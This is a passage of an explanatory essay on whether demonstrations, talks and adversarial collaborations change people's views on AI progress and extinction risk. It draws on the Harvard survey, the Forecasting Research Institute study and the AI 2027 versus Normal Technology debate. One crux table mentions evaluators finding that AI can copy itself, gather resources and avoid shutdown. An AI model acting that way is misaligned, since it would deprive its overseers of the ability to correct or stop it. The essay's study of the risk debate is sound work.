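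Byrnes also points out that people doubt the danger for different reasons. Some have mistaken ideas about how algorithms behave, which a demonstration might correct. Others expect people or institutions to prevent a disaster. Someone who thinks no company would switch on a dangerous system can accept everything in the demonstration without becoming more worried.

One reader replied that the demonstrations might be too weak. A person who had never seen a gun might laugh at the idea that a small piece of metal could hurt anyone from a distance, until someone used it to shoot an apple. Byrnes agreed that demonstrations would change some people's minds and were worthwhile for them. The reader then suggested that the remaining question was how many government decision-makers a demonstration would influence, and at what cost. Another reader thought that ChatGPT had already changed the minds of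 many people who doubted AI's capability, but that nobody could safely demonstrate an AI takeover to people who doubted one could happen.

Byrnes and his critics were arguing about extinction, but the same reasoning applies to less dramatic disagreements, such as the one between the two colleagues about how much customers' lawyers will slow things down.

In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that a single advance in AI tends to feel like a cheap trick, but when he considered many advances together, it seemed more as if people kept raising the standard for what counts as intelligence. If he is right, a series of demonstrations might persuade someone who would dismiss each one separately.

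### Demonstrations for officials

Advocates and companies have been showing AI to politicians without measuring the effect. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* describes an exhibition for Congress in which research groups from 14 universities took part. Visitors tried systems that designed new viruses, faked people's voices and misrepresented where drones were deployed. The organisers said they were confident that the exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass legislation.

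In May 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee saw a demonstration of Mythos, which Anthropic had held back from full public release because of security risks, according to Government Executive (2026). The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, later said, "I have seen what it can do". He argued that defenders needed access to frontier models to protect their systems (House Committee on Homeland Security, *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed*, 2026). Someone else could watch the same demonstration and conclude that nobody should have such a model. Garbarino's remarks also don't show whether he already supported giving defenders access before he saw Mythos.

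Seeing a new system can change a person's mind about timing as well as capability. Lucas Hansen co-founded CivAI, a nonprofit that demonstrates AI's dangers to officials. In Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, he said he had always expected AI to be hugely consequential, but ChatGPT convinced him the consequences would arrive within a couple of years. He already had an idea of how quickly AI was likely to improve, so he could tell from one new product that it was improving faster than he had expected. A person without those expectations would learn much less about the rate of progress from the same product.

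### No controlled test with agents

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to watch an AI agent complete a long task and then measured what they believed. The closest experiments use videos that describe AI. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video attributed more developed thinking and feeling to the models than the others did. The commentary during a demonstration could therefore affect what people think a system can do, separately from what the system does.

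Two newer experiments also rely on videos. Bottan and Preuss planned to show some participants a video on how technology can replace workers and others a video on how it can make workers more productive. Neither video demonstrates what an agent can do. Haslberger's *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* describes an experiment that comes closer to comparing reading forecasts with trying AI. It would show people in the United States and Germany either experts' predictions about AI's economic effects or a simulated encounter with AI as a co-worker or competitor. But the encounter is also on video, so participants couldn't give the AI a task of their own.

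A proper test would also have to account for how presenters choose what to show. Suppose the newsletter writer thinks the programmer is equally likely to have an agent that succeeds at a job 80% of the time or one that succeeds 20% of the time. If he runs the agent once in front of her and it succeeds, she should become much more confident that he has the reliable one. If he runs it ten times in private and shows her a success, she learns almost nothing, because even the unreliable agent has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8^10).

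| What she sees | Chance if the agent is reliable | Chance if it is unreliable | Chance it is reliable, given what she saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in a single live attempt | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| A success chosen from ten attempts | Almost 100% | 89% | 53% |

Demonstrations meant to show that AI is useless have the same problem, because the presenter can choose a failure. People tend to infer too much from one success or failure, as the experiments on single answers showed. A viewer would learn more by choosing several jobs herself and counting all the results.

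Even that would mainly show her how capable the model is at those jobs. To learn how fast models are improving, she would need to give the same jobs to last year's model, or repeat them with a new model next year. Researchers could make this comparison in one session by randomly assigning people to use an old model, a new one or both, without telling them which was which. This would finally test the advice to try a better model, and people who used both would see how much had changed.

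The consequences would be harder to include. She might see in an afternoon that an agent can update every help page in an hour, but not whether the company would then employ fewer writers or publish more pages. To learn that, she would have to watch what companies did after they got the agent.

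## Talks and organized debates

People who watch a demonstration see only what the presenter chose to show, but in a longer exchange they can raise objections and hear an informed person answer them. Researchers have recorded people's opinions before and after at least two such exchanges. Both were about the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity, which is a narrower subject than how much AI's progress matters.

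### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the danger of AI that far surpasses people. He summarised his case in 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes answering Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and had collected counterarguments from colleagues. Kestin asked, for example, whether models trained on human writing might understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

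For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) gave the audience an anonymous survey before and after the event. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after the event. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer, six gave a lower one and 54 didn't change theirs. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and a few people moving up one range can shift the median by 20 points.

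People who were new to the subject changed their answers most.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, the estimates of people who knew more about the arguments did not differ significantly from those of people who knew less. Afterwards, those who knew less gave higher estimates, which suggests that they weren't just catching up with the others. They may have been persuaded by a case whose weaknesses they hadn't had time to find, or the others may have been too set in their views. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when hearing an expert speak could have made some people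 rate their earlier knowledge lower.

The method was better than the one in Wilson's pilot, because people gave an estimate twice instead of saying whether they had changed their minds. But there was still no control group, so nobody knows how many answers would have changed after an evening on another subject. Some people may have felt they ought to sound more worried after listening to Soares, who was also one of the two researchers. Nobody asked the audience again weeks later, when the effect might have faded.

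The audience wasn't typical either. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% of those who answered both surveys already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question about extinction or disempowerment was 5%. A different speaker or a skeptical audience could have produced quite different results.

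Even if these estimates changed a lot, we would learn little about the disagreement between the newsletter writer and the programmer. He could expect AI to transform every industry and still think it very unlikely to kill anyone. She could come home from the talk more frightened of what companies might build in 20 years without changing her opinion of what they sell now.

### Eight weeks with the other side

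A one-evening talk or debate may be too short to change the mind of someone who has already thought about the subject. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for months, and neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters never properly understood the arguments about AI.

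The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* how they chose 22 people who disagreed strongly. In the tournament, the 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

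Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group. They began these calls by summarising each other's views.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or there was almost no economy. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

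Even this small convergence mostly didn't come from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six cited a better understanding of a historical argument about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each group could list most of the other's best arguments. The sceptics left out one of the concerned group's main points, that humanity's survival also depends on many things going right. But they knew the case for concern far better than most people who reject it, and their views still hardly changed.

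### Events that would have changed their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. Suppose the programmer thinks there is a 70% chance that his company will need far fewer programmers in five years, and the newsletter writer puts the chance at 20%. They decide that a good crux is whether customers' lawyers will approve, within six months, using agents on billing data.

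She gives quick approval a 25% chance. If it happens, she will raise her estimate to 50%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 10%. He gives it a 60% chance, and his two estimates are 80% and 55%. A person's current estimate should equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

current estimate = (chance of the event × estimate if it happens) + (chance it doesn't happen × estimate if it doesn't)

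For her this is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%, and for him it is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 55% = 70%. They are 50 points apart now, and will be 30 points apart if the lawyers approve quickly and 45 if they don't. Either answer will bring them closer but won't end the disagreement, because they also disagree about how much the lawyers matter.

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 cruxes that would have an answer by 2030, and everyone made forecasts for the best of them. The table shows the median estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe for some of these events. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

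| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 6% | 32.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 28% | 16.7% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 40% | 18.9% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
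| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20% | 23.8% | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| American economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Learning whether the first event had happened would do the most to bring the two sides together. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, but many would have taken a real demonstration of dangerous abilities seriously. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

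Part of the reason is that a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think it likely that evidence will soon raise it to 1%. If she gave that a 50% chance, her current estimate would already have to be at least 0.5%. People who are nearly certain will therefore rarely be able to name a likely event that would change their minds.

Each group also expected to learn a lot from whether people it trusted changed their minds. This could be reasonable, since a trusted expert who changes her mind has probably seen new evidence. But an argument may then have little effect until it persuades someone the listener trusts.

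Although their main estimates differed, the two groups gave similar forecasts of how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the sceptics' median forecast for the year in which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Like the economists who forecast different growth for the same scenario, they disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the world.

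These estimates are from 2023, and the institute doesn't seem to have published a second round with the same people. Some of the events have probably happened already. The median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 seems to be the kind of result they had in mind. But both groups had said that such an event would barely change their estimates, so the proof would not have reduced their disagreement.

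Both superforecasters and experts have underestimated AI capabilities. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030, but AI reached that standard in 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months and found that superforecasters had been further off than AI experts. This is a reason to trust the experts more about the pace of progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* left open whether it is also a reason to trust them about 2100.

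### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

The debate between the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams is closer to the two colleagues' disagreement because it covers the economy and daily life as well as catastrophe.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors at the AI Futures Project think that automated AI research could soon lead to AI that does virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. That AI could also learn new jobs as well as the best people do, so workers whose tasks it took over could no longer rely on moving to others.

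Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" to contrast their view with the habit of treating it as a separate species that acts on its own, not to suggest that it is unimportant. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a new capability changes society only after several further stages, each with its own delays. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan used programming as an example. The first stage is language models, and it is the only one that a faster model directly speeds up. Next come products such as code editors with AI, then individuals who make simple apps with them, and eventually software adapted to each person.

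In their joint article in Asterisk, the two teams agreed on 11 points, several of them conditional. Kokotajlo's team accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything the best people can. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if such AI arrived and came into use within ten years, "things would not be normal at all". Both teams thought AI would be at least as important as the internet.

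The teams also agreed about what governments and companies should do now. They wanted outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They thought that AI shouldn't control critical systems by itself and that a company secretly improving its AI very rapidly would be dangerous. A person can support these positions without deciding which team is right about the 2030s.

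Some of the agreement is weaker than it sounds. The teams wrote that it was "possible" for AI to beat human experts on all the leading tests by 2027 or 2028, and their forecast about booking a flight was just as vague. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance and someone who gives it 60% can both call it possible. Without probabilities, readers can't tell whether the teams disagree about how likely these events are, and nobody can properly score the forecasts later.

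The two sides continued to disagree about how much can be learned from test results about a model's ability to do real work, and about how quickly AI capabilities have consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a model could outperform people on a programming test and still be unable to replace programmers. Kokotajlo's side accepted that a gap exists between doing well on tests and doing real work, but thought it was smaller.

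### What each side says now

Both teams had expected that AI as capable as the best people would probably not arrive before 2029. In November 2025, the three authors on Kokotajlo's side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than those they gave when they published *AI 2027*. Three months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the speed in their scenario. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%.

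Their forecasts then moved earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

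The largest change came on 10 November 2026, almost exactly a year after the joint article. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

The main reason Lifland and his co-authors gave was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% under even the boldest version of their own model. The estimate concerns one company, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere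 from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and his co-authors also said they had published quickly and might have made errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who are on the other side, published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. In it they announced a nonprofit research organisation that will study what slows AI's effects on society. They called advanced AI transformative, but still expected the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress would. They also wrote that institutions need serious reform and that society should become better at withstanding harm from AI.

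In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said his framework would hold unless something like recursive self-improvement broke the pattern. He took that possibility seriously, but argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. So if AI replaces the best AI researchers in 2027, the other side will have been right about the pace of progress, but Narayanan could still be right about jobs. A better test of his view on jobs would be how long employers take to hand over work after AI becomes able to do it.

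The newsletter writer could therefore accept every forecast that Lifland and his co-authors make about research and still side with Narayanan about her company.

### How often debate produces agreement

In all of these exchanges, each side states the crux of the disagreement, names an observation that would change its mind, and records a forecast before anyone knows the answer.

Finding the crux can be difficult because the disagreement may not be about facts. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, separates the two sides' premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral views. A forecast can test a claim about facts or causes, but it can't settle a disagreement between the two colleagues about whether better software is worth the lost jobs.

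When debaters say what would change their minds, they have to be specific. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalled that Narayanan had said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Companies now sell agents that do many kinds of office work, but two people could still disagree about whether any of them meets this description unless they had first agreed on a list of errands and how many the assistant had to complete.

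People are less likely to misremember a forecast as correct if it was written down. Because Kokotajlo's team had recorded dates and numbers, it could measure in February how far progress was behind its scenario, and show in November how badly its model had missed the speed-up. The joint article had fewer numbers, but one of its forecasts already looks doubtful, even though both teams agreed on it. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By autumn 2026, mathematicians were reporting that AI could produce new results with little or no help. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so the forecast could still hold for other sciences.

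The method has rarely led one side to accept the other's view. The sceptics and the concerned participants of 2023 finished almost as far apart as they started. The joint article describes a lot of common ground, but much of it seems to have existed before the two sides met, as their failed search for disagreements suggests. Two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a middle ground between the two positions was hard to find.

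Scholars in other fields report somewhat more movement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars asked about their collaborations with opponents said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs. Another 24% said neither had, and about 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of this last group said they had learned when each theory holds, though neither side gave up its own. These results are self-reported, and people who agree to work with an opponent are probably more willing than most to change their minds.

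In the debates about AI, outside events changed more minds than opponents did. Concerned participants in 2023 became less worried after seeing how governments responded to GPT-4, and Kokotajlo's team moved its dates in 2026 because of METR's estimate. They might have reacted the same way without any debate, but they had already written down their beliefs, so others could see how much their views had changed.
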